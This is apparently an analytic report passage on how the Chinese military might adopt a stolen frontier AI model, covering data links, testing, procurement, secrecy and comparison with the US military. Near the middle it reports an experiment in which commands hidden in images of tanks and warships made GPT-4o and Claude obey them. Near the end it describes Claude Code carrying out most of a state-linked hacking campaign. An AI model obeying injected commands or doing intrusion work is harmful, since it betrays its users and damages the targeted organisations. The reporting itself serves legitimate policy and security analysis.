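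The leadership also sets explicit limits on AI. China's military has warned that AI cannot replace human decisions on the battlefield (The Star, *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). Researchers who built an experimental AI commander confined it to a laboratory. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* connects this confinement to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the party's Central Military Commission may mobilize the PLA. Stokes expects the leadership to hesitate before using AI in strategic decisions, but he also thinks it might come to trust programmable machines more than people, and he leaves open which tendency will prevail.

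The PLA can probably use a stolen model soon for translation, staff work and central planning, where it would strengthen the leadership's existing control. Giving junior commanders a model and the freedom to act on it would probably be far harder. The PLA would need that reform to fight a fast-moving battle, but Blasko found that some commanders did not dare, or were not willing or able, to use the new kinds of forces they already had.

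### Whether the victim would do better

A country that is slow to adopt a stolen model loses little if the country it stole from is even slower. Horowitz expects leading militaries to find disruptive change hardest, and the American forces have prestigious aircraft, successful habits and senior officers who built their careers on both. Stokes adds that the American purchasing system is too often stuck in the twentieth century and that service cultures are sometimes reluctant to change.

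The PLA has less past success to defend than the U.S. military, so it may accept a disruptive use of the model sooner. If it did, the stolen model could give it more power than the same model gives the United States.

That outcome is less likely because weaker militaries tend to imitate stronger ones even when it does not suit them, as Theo Farrell found in the Irish army after independence. The PLA's concept of multi-domain precision warfare already resembles an American plan for linking sensors and weapons across the services. If the PLA used a stolen model mainly as American staffs use theirs, it would not overtake the US military.

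The other is that new concepts are harder to obtain than technology. Stokes points out that China could imitate or steal much of what it needed in the earlier stages of modernization, whereas intelligentization requires ways of fighting that nobody has yet developed. Chinese experts seem to know this. Bresnick read about 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. In *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), he reports that the writers hoped to leapfrog the United States eventually but believed China was still behind. Some thought the gap was growing, and many doubted that soldiers would trust the systems.

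## Data, networks and testing

A language model learns from data collected before a certain date, so its weights cannot contain a ship's position this morning. An officer who asks about the ship has to give the model the latest reports. Two writers made this point in August 2024 in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. They thought that a large model could work as an encyclopedia but depended on current intelligence and could not replace it, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence.

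A force that steals a model must still provide its own data, networks and testing. To supply the model with data, it has to store what its sensors detect in a form that software can read, and move those records between the services. Because the records are secret, the model has to run on a network that outsiders cannot reach. Specialised work may also require fine-tuning on military data, and commanders need test results that show when to trust the model's answers.

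### One request, from sensor to commander

Suppose a PLA headquarters wants to know whether a ship 600 kilometres from the Chinese coast is a supply ship that refuels an American carrier group. A radar satellite has detected the ship, an air force drone has filmed it, a navy listening post has picked up its radar signals, and its transponder is broadcasting a merchant ship's name. The duty officer asks the model which ship it is.

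Any of the four reports may be wrong. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found that some Chinese experts worried about how well their sensors work at sea, how to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters, and how to deal with decoys and camouflage. The transponder is the easiest of the four to fake. A ship's crew can transmit a false identity, much as a Chinese drone transmitted the identities of other aircraft while flying towards the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan, according to USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

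The drone then has to send its film to the headquarters. Writers covered by Bresnick's study complained of narrow bandwidth, jamming and slow satellite links, and some thought it often "impossible" to get data from a vehicle to a processing centre in real time. If the film is 40 minutes old, a ship moving at 20 knots (37 kilometres per hour) could be anywhere within about 25 kilometres of where the drone saw it, an area of about 1,900 square kilometres. With one ship for every 200 square kilometres, that area would contain about ten ships. If the film is five minutes old, the area is only 30 square kilometres and will usually contain only one ship. The same links matter if the PLA attacks, because, according to Small Wars Journal, many modern weapons fly much farther than the sensors on their launchers can see.

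Next, software has to work out that the radar outline, the film and the signals belong to one ship. Chinese experts told their colleagues that the PLA found it difficult to combine data from radar, cameras and sonar. The software also needs records of known ships to compare with the reports. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. If the last confirmed sighting of the supply ship is recorded only in a logbook at a naval base, the model can't use it.

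An example with invented numbers shows why combining the sensors is worthwhile. Suppose the area contains 1,000 ships, 10 of them warships, and a recognition program labels 95 percent of each kind correctly. With two sensors, the headquarters flags a ship only if both programs label it a warship.

| What the headquarters has | Warships flagged | Civilian ships flagged | Share of flagged ships that are warships |
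|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, 95 percent accurate | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16 percent |
| One sensor, 99 percent accurate | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50 percent |
| Two linked sensors, each 95 percent accurate | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78 percent |
| Two linked sensors, each 99 percent accurate | 9.8 | 0.1 | 99 percent |

In this example, linking two services' sensors helps more than a much better program does, but the better program still helps a lot, which is consistent with the weak version of the argument. The figures assume that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, so a decoy that fooled both would undo the benefit of the link. The figures may also overstate the thief's gain, because specialised programs would do most of the recognition and a stolen language model might not improve them.

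The language model would mostly read those programs' results alongside port records, intercepted messages and older reports, and write a judgement. It may invent a port visit to fill a gap, or an enemy may mislead it. Sunny Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) describes an experiment by a military-linked university in Nanjing. (Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, is not the Cheung who studied China's defence industry.) Researchers there hid written commands in images of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly obeyed them. A stolen copy of a model with this weakness would have it too.

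### The barriers that Chinese experts named

Bresnick did his study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He read 130 journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles, all from 2020 to 2022. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 gave no affiliation or came from elsewhere. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the state.

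The authors complained about data, network security, sensors, communications, standards, testing and the trustworthiness of AI. They pointed out that the PLA had little combat data for training because it had not fought a recent war, and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting. Data from a real battle would be hard to label, because nobody can be sure what happened when the enemy is trying to deceive. Some wrote that the PLA kept poor track of its data. On standards, they wrote that developers had built new systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions" and that these systems did not work together.

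Bresnick warns that these perceptions may not match reality. Many of the authors had no access to secret programmes, and those who did could not write about them. He thinks authors writing mainly for other Chinese defence experts were unlikely to misdescribe the technology deliberately. But some stood to gain money if the government took a problem seriously. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor industry association wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones and that the government should fund companies to improve them. Staff of a data link laboratory were also among the most frequent contributors. The naval academy's complaint about paper records is more believable because its authors had less obvious reason to exaggerate.

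Fear may have led authors to understate the PLA's weaknesses, because criticizing it can damage their careers. Bresnick therefore counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, even when the author had not described a problem. This probably includes some disguised criticism, but it also includes ordinary advice, since an engineer may recommend better sensors even when the current ones are good.

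His search terms combined AI or machine learning with weapons, nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. The study is therefore better evidence about targeting and combat systems than about translation or staff work, which depend less on sensors and data links.

Most of the articles also predate ChatGPT, and some call AI "weak" and suited only to narrow tasks. Language models have since improved greatly. Stealing a frontier model would give a military that improvement, but not combat data, common standards or better radio links.

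### Whether the barriers have shrunk

The PLA has since reorganized to deal with its weak links. In April 2024 it created the Information Support Force. According to Descamps (2026), in *Open by Design, Exposed by Default*, the force oversees the networks and communications the whole PLA uses to collect and share data. One organization in charge of networks can impose a common standard more easily than separate services can agree on one, but the force's creation does not show that the services now share more data.

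In 2026 Bresnick and two colleagues also judged that China had already advanced significantly in linking platforms and sensors, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. They found that the PLA was testing AI for tracking ships. According to DefenseScoop's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's annual report on China, Beijing kept investing in 2024 in AI to analyse reconnaissance and support decisions. The investment and tests show that the PLA is working on the problem, but not how much of it remains unsolved.

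In October 2026, three PLA Daily authors wrote that incompatible formats, differing technical standards and old systems that are hard to connect still existed "to varying degrees". Their article, *研究军事、研究战争、研究打仗丨找准智能化条件下数据治理着力点*, appeared on 中国军网, the military's official news site. They also complained of "data islands", which are records that one department holds and others cannot easily use, and said a considerable share of stored data was "asleep" because analysis software could not read it. They wanted developers to build every new system to common standards, engineers to convert old systems in order of urgency, and planners to check where a project's data would come from before approving it.

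Two of these complaints, about standards and sharing, match what Bresnick found in articles four to six years older. The newer authors may stress the problem because such articles are meant to urge improvement. The PLA may also have improved its links and then found that AI needs better ones. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that the PLA has probably made progress on connecting its sensors but has not solved the problem of sharing data between departments.

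### ChatBIT

PLA researchers have already adapted a foreign model whose weights they had. In a 2024 paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a model for intelligence work and military questions. They built it from Llama 13B, an early open-weight model from the American company Meta. They fine-tuned it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to Pomfret and Pang in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Meta's licence prohibits military use, but the company has little power to enforce the ban.

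Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. If each record contained 500 tokens, they would total 50 million, or 0.005 percent of the trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 13B. But fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training. Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, was fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations.

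The content of the records matters more than their number. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues could score better because it has picked up the vocabulary. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave an accurate description and Vicuna a wrong one. This improvement is useful, but the answer is available in public documents, so it is weak evidence that ChatBIT could identify a ship from that morning's reports. Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. According to Haver, its developers thought current language models invented too much for direct use in open-source intelligence.

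Chinese researchers noted that Llama's training data had little military content and not enough Chinese. Today's frontier models are far better at Chinese, so the language gap would be much smaller in a stolen one. Their training data also includes a great deal of published military writing, but not the PLA's secret reports.

A lack of computing power rarely prevents a force from adding that knowledge. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional blocks of numbers. For a block of 25 million weights (5,000 by 5,000), it might train two blocks of 5,000 by 8, which together contain 80,000 numbers, or about 0.3 percent as many.

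Secrecy is a harder obstacle. In 2023 researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that they had too little text for training intelligence models and that using state secrets to train them was difficult. A model can reveal what it was trained on to anyone who uses it, so a force that trains one on secrets from ten departments can safely give it only to people allowed to see the secrets of all ten.

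Haver describes a defence company's 2024 patent application that shows one way around this. The inventors would turn five kinds of intelligence, from intercepted signals to agents' reports, into nine datasets and use them to improve ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight model. They would also keep a separate database that updates in real time. When an officer asks a question, software would add the relevant records to the request, so the model could use new reports without further training. The software could also leave out records the officer has no right to see. The application describes only a plan, and Haver cautions that developers have reason to exaggerate. But if someone built the datasets, the PLA could use them with any later model, including a stolen one.

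### Unit 96941 and the value of a closed network

A stolen model can run on networks with no connection to the outside world, which hold much of the PLA's most useful data. A paid service cannot reach that data, and staff who used one would reveal to the developer what the PLA is interested in.

In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents on distillation, including over 60 that Sunny Cheung had analysed for the Jamestown Foundation. In one of the papers, from 2025, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 judged models from outside companies unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries so that it could do the job entirely within military networks. Reuters calls the code sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' judgement unless they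 sent OpenAI only code they thought safe to reveal.

In his own article, Cheung describes what appears to be the same study and says the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries. He thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, but Reuters describes it as an intelligence and cyber unit.

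With stolen weights, the unit would not have needed this detour. It could have run the strong model on its own network and given it the classified code directly. It could also have used that model to train smaller ones on secret material, without the developer noticing and blocking the requests. A thief can record the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, which is more useful for training a smaller model than the finished text.

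The smaller models could also help with the weak data links. Reuters cites a 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences tried a similar approach to recognizing targets in simulated operations with ships, drones and unmanned submarines. In the ship example, ten minutes of film at 5 megabits a second comes to 375 megabytes, while a message with the ship's type, position and time fits in about one kilobyte. A drone that recognizes the ship on its own can therefore work with a much weaker link, but if it is wrong, headquarters has no film to check.

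None of this is unique to theft, since the PLA can also run a downloaded DeepSeek model on a closed network and could use it to train smaller models. Theft adds a better model that the developer would never let the PLA install. That advantage is large for difficult work on secret material, such as finding flaws in classified software, and small for tasks that open models already do well. The code summaries may have been such a task, since a small model could match GPT-3.5 at them.

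Cheung notes that Chinese researchers publish one to two years after doing the work, so the papers show how those researchers used the models of 2023 and 2024 and set a minimum for what the PLA can do now. The papers are not a representative sample of PLA practice, because the reviewers searched for distillation and found mostly experiments. They show that PLA researchers understand the value of a model they can run themselves, but they do not show that ordinary units have the networks to use one.

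A strong model might also repair some of the PLA's data. It could transcribe paper logbooks, convert files between formats and write the software that connects old systems, which is much of the work called for in PLA Daily. This is the best reason to think that a stolen model could shorten its own adoption lag. But someone would still have to scan the logbooks, the offices that own the data would have to agree to hand it over, and any sightings that nobody wrote down would still be missing.

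### Testing and trust

If the headquarters does get an answer about the ship, the commander still has to decide whether to believe it. The commander needs to know how often this model, with these sensors, has been wrong about similar ships, because a general reputation for capability is not much help.

As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Twenty perfect identifications in an exercise are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 15 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the PLA would need about 300 tests without a mistake.

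The rule holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones. The PLA can record American ships in peacetime, but in a war their crews would probably turn off transponders, jam radars and use decoys. The experts in Bresnick's study accepted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation, and complained of high costs and a lack of testing standards. Some argued that developers should test each part separately and then the whole system, since a good model can fail because of a bad link.

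The developer's published test results would save a thief some testing, but they do not cover Chinese sensors or the thief's fine-tuned version. If the force has kept 300 sensor recordings with the correct answers, its engineers could test a new model in a day. If they have to arrange new exercises at sea, testing could use up much of a six-month lead over open models.

Officers using an untested model may ignore good advice, or accept bad advice because it comes from a machine. The PLA's public answer is that a human commander always makes the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and found that 45 asserted this in 2018 and 153 in 2025. That is 3.4 times as many, but the newspaper's coverage of AI also grew 2.6 times, so most of the increase reflects greater interest in AI. Lim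 also notes that an official newspaper shows what the institution is committed to, but not what officers privately think.

A military still needs to test a model when a person makes the final decision. A commander who does not know the model's error rate can either have staff check every answer by hand, which loses most of the time the model saved, or approve the answers without checking them.

The test results may also be false. UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, a Ukrainian summary of Lim's essay, reports his argument that purges of senior officers have made honest reporting dangerous. Officers who fear punishment may overstate their units' readiness, and an AI system that uses their reports would make the errors look like independent findings. This affects data about the PLA's own forces more than radar images of an American ship, but a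 unit that tests its own ship-recognition system has the same reason to report that it passed. An independent tester could catch a false report by running the system on recordings the unit had never seen, if other units would share them.

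## Bureaucracy: buying, staffing and approving military AI

A stolen model that has passed its tests is still on a laboratory's servers. Before a brigade can use it, an office has to pay for more servers, a security department has to approve the model for a secret network, commanders have to release people to run it, and a senior official has to accept the blame if it fails. These offices follow rules that they wrote mostly for other purchases, and any one office can delay the project.

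### Buying in small trials

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found none for a major weapons system. They think the PLA was running trials, probably expecting little from each, and advertised openly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry.

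Horowitz treats spending on experimentation as a sign that a force can change, and the PLA does fairly well on this measure. But many of its requests are open only to companies that have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest firms. The PLA does not always insist on this requirement, since it has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years, focusing on the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that did not report any state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The 243 companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

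State-owned companies still took most of the money, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million for the newer group, and their average contract was more than four times as large. The two groups are also hard to separate. The most successful of the newer suppliers, iFlytek Digital, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped the government build its surveillance systems. McFaul and colleagues accept that many such firms have informal or hidden ties to the state.

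The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. By the earlier estimate, one copy of a trillion-parameter model costs about $280,000 a year in rented chips, so an average contract would pay for about eleven months of running one copy, with nothing left for other costs. Serving 10,000 staff would cost about $3 million a year, or about a dozen average contracts. A unit can probably try out a model on a budget like this, but general use needs approval from someone higher up. These figures leave out classified contracts, which may be larger.

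### Requests that name DeepSeek

By October 2024, the PLA had begun asking for specific commercial language models. That month it sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account by the Indian news agency IANS of the November report from Congress. The PLA came to favour DeepSeek after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

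The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of such documents over six months. Reuters could not verify all of them, according to BusinessWorld. Even if all are genuine, they are a tiny share of the notices on a purchasing site that posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi firm that builds its machines around Huawei chips and is cleared for classified work.

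In January 2026 the PLA looked for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. Like the Anhui unit's request, this suggests that the buyer wants to be able to switch models, which would also make it easier to install a stolen one later.

These documents are evidence of intent and experimentation, not of systems in use. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but concede that purchasing documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. The Jamestown Foundation calls the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". According to IANS, the congressional committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used it.

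The requests show that the purchasing system can move quickly. The Anhui unit asked for its cyber training system in March 2025, about two months after R1 came out. If the supplier had the usual three to six months to deliver, the unit would have received the system five to eight months after R1's release. That is fast for a military, but it would still use up most or all of a six-month lead.

### Getting a model past the security officer

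An official must separately approve connecting a model to a secret network, and that official has more to lose than to gain by saying yes. The unit that uses the model gets most of the credit if it works, but investigators will ask who approved it if it leaks secrets or contains a trap.

PLA researchers have raised such worries even about DeepSeek, a Chinese model they can discuss freely. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some feared the published code would help attackers manipulate the model or extract data. Supporters proposed checks such as watermarks for tracing leaks. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and warned that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

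DeepSeek also has political advantages. Its founder met Xi Jinping in February 2025, and Chinese officials present its success as proof of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning that China controls its own AI. An officer who proposes DeepSeek is backing a national achievement as well as a useful program, while one who proposes a stolen American model has to argue that the PLA should depend on its main adversary's software, even though PLA purchasing notices often require domestic technology. A stolen model would have to be clearly better than DeepSeek to overcome that objection.

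The party's control of information is another obstacle. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools that recover deleted data from phones, detect private networks that get around censorship, and score people by the risky websites they have registered on. Some of these tools may be for watching civilians, but others look like checks on the PLA's own members. In many companies, employees started using chatbots before their managers had a policy. Soldiers who expect their phones to be inspected are less likely to do the same, so the PLA may learn about new uses mainly through projects their superiors have approved.

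Central control can also speed up adoption. Chinese officials spread DeepSeek widely through government offices and companies during 2025, and an order from the Central Military Commission could presumably push a model through the PLA in the same way. Orders are better at getting a model installed everywhere than at getting people to admit where it fails, which they have to do before anyone can fix the problems.

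### Purges and people

The recent purges have hit the PLA's procurement officials particularly hard. Li Shangfu ran its equipment department from 2017 to 2022, then became defence minister, and the party expelled him for corruption in 2024. Zhang Youxia, who ran the department before Li, became China's most senior general, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of him too. By then Xi had removed five of the six generals who joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022.

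Analysts disagree about how the investigations will affect the PLA. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China concluded that they very probably risk disrupting the PLA's operations in the short term, but that the PLA could emerge stronger if it used them to remove the causes of corruption. Lim argues that fear of punishment makes honest reporting dangerous, which suggests lasting damage. If Xi turns to AI because he distrusts his generals, the PLA might adopt it faster, at least at the top.

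The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth, according to McFaul and colleagues. The investigation of corrupt procurement was already under way, so it did not stop small AI contracts. But the count ends before the purge reached Zhang, and small contracts are the least likely to need a general's signature. The effect on a large programme, such as putting one model into every theatre command, could be much worse.

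There is a similar dispute about training. Timothy Heath of RAND argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025) that the PLA exists first to keep the party in power, and that its units spend up to 40 percent of their training time on political subjects. If so, training on even a well-chosen model would have to compete with other military training for the remaining hours. Probasco and colleagues instead see an organization that experiments quickly and wants to learn what works, and they warn that America's lead in building models does not guarantee a lead in using them.

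Both descriptions could be accurate, because they are about different people. A research unit in Beijing can experiment quickly while a brigade spends its afternoons on political study. PLA conscripts serve for two years, so an ordinary unit soon loses whatever it teaches them about checking a model's answers unless longer-serving sergeants and officers learn it too. A stolen model would probably reach the research unit first and might not spread beyond it.

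### What secrecy adds to the burden

Everything so far also applies to a model that the PLA downloaded legally. A stolen model's origin also has to be hidden. If the developer discovers the theft, it can close the route the thieves used and search its own copy for inputs that mislead the stolen one. The agency that stole the model therefore has good reason to tell few people, particularly if it hopes to steal the next version.

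The secret quickly becomes hard to keep, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each person who knows it has a small, independent chance each year of giving it away through carelessness, defection or a hacked phone.

| People who know the origin | Secret lasts a year if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking | Secret lasts a year if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 percent | 99.5 percent |
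| 1,000 | 37 percent | 90 percent |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01 percent | 37 percent |

A team of 50 can keep the model's origin secret for a while, but 10,000 staff probably can't. The PLA could hide the origin from them by putting the stolen model behind an ordinary chat window, giving it a Chinese name and telling users that it is a military version of a domestic model. Users might notice if it described itself as an American product, but that would prove little, because Chinese models sometimes do this too. DeepSeek's V3 occasionally called itself ChatGPT when it came out.

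The Soviet bomb project handled stolen information in a similar way. From 1943 its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the material that spies had collected in Britain and America and used it to guide his colleagues, most of whom did not know its source. This shows that a few informed people can steer a large project. But Kurchatov's colleagues were building their own bomb and could check each step by experiment, whereas the people who maintain a stolen model need to know what it is.

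An engineer who thinks the model is a version of Qwen will look for faults in the wrong place. A tester who thinks so will compare it with the wrong published results and miss the real model's known weaknesses. So at least the people who run, fine-tune and test the model at each site have to know what it really is. If 40 headquarters each had an isolated copy and five informed engineers, 200 people would know. If each of them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret in a year, it would have an 82 percent chance of lasting that year.

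The PLA also could not use its fastest purchasing route to get help with a stolen American model, because it would have to keep the model secret. It can advertise for a DeepSeek system and let dozens of small companies compete to adapt it, but it would have to take a stolen model to organizations that already have clearance. These include some private firms, such as 100 Trust, but most are the state companies and defence institutes that the open requests were meant to supplement. The PLA may also have quieter ways to get help. IANS reports that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not describe what the visitors discussed.

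PLA researchers publish papers and file patents on how they use DeepSeek, which earns them credit and lets others find their mistakes. A team that adapts a stolen model can't publish or patent its work outside its own circle. The best engineers may therefore prefer projects they can put on their record, although money and patriotic duty might partly make up for this.

The thief therefore has to trade off how long it keeps its access against how widely it uses the model. If the PLA restricts the model to 50 specialists, it can keep the theft secret and perhaps steal again, but most of the force cannot use the model. If it gives the model to everyone, it has to expect the developer to find out. Secrecy is a light burden for a cyber unit or a central planning staff, which already work in secret. The burden would also shrink if China stopped caring about exposure, for example in a war, when the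 diplomatic damage from admitting a theft would hardly matter.

### The United States, where access is lawful

The American armed forces do not have to hide the AI models they use. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it can get help from the developers' own engineers, which a thief cannot. If getting the models were the main difficulty, the American armed forces should have had little trouble adopting them.

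In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the department an "AI-first" force. Much of it is about removing internal obstacles in data sharing, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. Another obstacle it lists is the authorization to operate, the formal security approval a system needs before it can run on a military network. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also told the department to arrange with suppliers to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing models to buy.

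The obstacles on this list are much the same as those that PLA authors complain about, even though the Pentagon has legal access, more money and support from the developers. This is good evidence that access alone does not produce adoption. The list is weaker evidence of how long the delay is, because a strategy that promises reform has to describe problems worth reforming.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the Pentagon did not give its whole workforce of about three million access to commercial chatbots until December 2025, when it opened the site GenAI.mil. The Air Force and other branches had run smaller experiments before then. If a stolen model took three years to reach general use, it would by then be far behind the free models.

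Use grew very quickly after the site opened. By March 2026 the department counted about 1.2 million users, roughly 40 percent of the workforce, who had sent about 40 million prompts. That is about 33 prompts per user in three months, or one every two working days. The earlier cost estimate assumed 20 requests a day. Some people no doubt used the site constantly while others tried it once, and these figures don't show whether the work improved.

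Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), an earlier CSET study, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines data from many sensors for commanders. The corps estimated that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. It achieved this through repeated exercises that began in 2020, with software engineers working alongside the soldiers. Reorganizing around software brought a large gain, but it took one corps several years, and the comparison is the corps's own.

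In December 2025 the Army also created a specialist field for AI officers, so that people with AI skills can be promoted without leaving AI work. Most of these officers will take many years to reach senior rank.

Some of this counts against the theory, which would lead us to expect the American forces to change slowly. Their chatbot reached more than a million people within three months of its launch. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that Horowitz would predict fast uptake here, because a chatbot for office work requires little reorganization. But if we call a use easy whenever a force adopts it quickly and demanding whenever it doesn't, no evidence could count against the theory.

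To avoid this, we have to judge how demanding a use is before looking at its uptake. Targeting with Maven changes who does the work and how many people it takes, so it should count as demanding. That makes the corps's success a small exception to the expectation that a dominant force will resist such changes. The PLA's quick requests for DeepSeek are weaker evidence against the theory, because outsiders don't know how many of the systems reached ordinary units.

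Unlike a thief, a military that uses an AI model lawfully can lose access to it in a contract dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic went to court.

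The dispute also gives a rough idea of how long a force takes to replace a model it relies on. Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, although the Pentagon's own target for bringing in a new model was 30 days. Six months may have been more time than they needed, and removing a model from classified systems is harder than adding one to an office website. But if a well-funded force with several lawful suppliers needs anything like six months to change models in its most sensitive systems, the PLA is unlikely to do it in one month.

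## Uses that need little organizational change

The obstacles in the PLA's data, purchasing and security rules matter most when a large force has to use the model. But a rival could give a stolen model to fifty specialists in one building without any brigade having to change the way it fights. This is the strongest objection to the argument that adoption capacity limits what a rival gains from a theft, because it holds even if Horowitz's theory is right, as long as some valuable uses of AI need little reorganization.

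The precedent is nuclear weapons, which Horowitz rates as expensive but easy for an armed force to absorb. A stolen model costs far less, since running one copy takes only about 16 chips by the earlier estimate. But its effect is less certain. Even a crude bomb does enormous damage, while a small unit with a good model may achieve a great deal or very little, depending on the task and the other side's defenses.

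In Horowitz's scheme, a cheap innovation that requires little reorganization should spread fast and give nobody a long lead. A model that its developer keeps back is an exception, because few others can get it at any price. For uses that need little reorganization, a rival may lack only the model, which it can get by theft.

### An espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic banned the accounts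 over the ten days after it noticed the activity.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from surveying a network to breaking into it. The company describes one stage in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

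Klein said the hardest part was building the software that ran the operation and passed tasks to the model, which people had to build themselves. The operators also had to check the results, since Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Adopting the model therefore took new routines and skills, but a small team could develop these without waiting for an army to reform.

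The campaign may not have involved the PLA. Klein said that the targets fitted the goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. If the ministry was behind the campaign, the PLA's committees, paper logbooks and purchasing rules did not affect it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic made the attribution with "high confidence", but Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the account gave defenders nothing to act on and described things that existing tools could already do. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared technical details privately.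 The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work the model carried out. The group may have gained less than that suggests if ordinary software could have done some of the steps.

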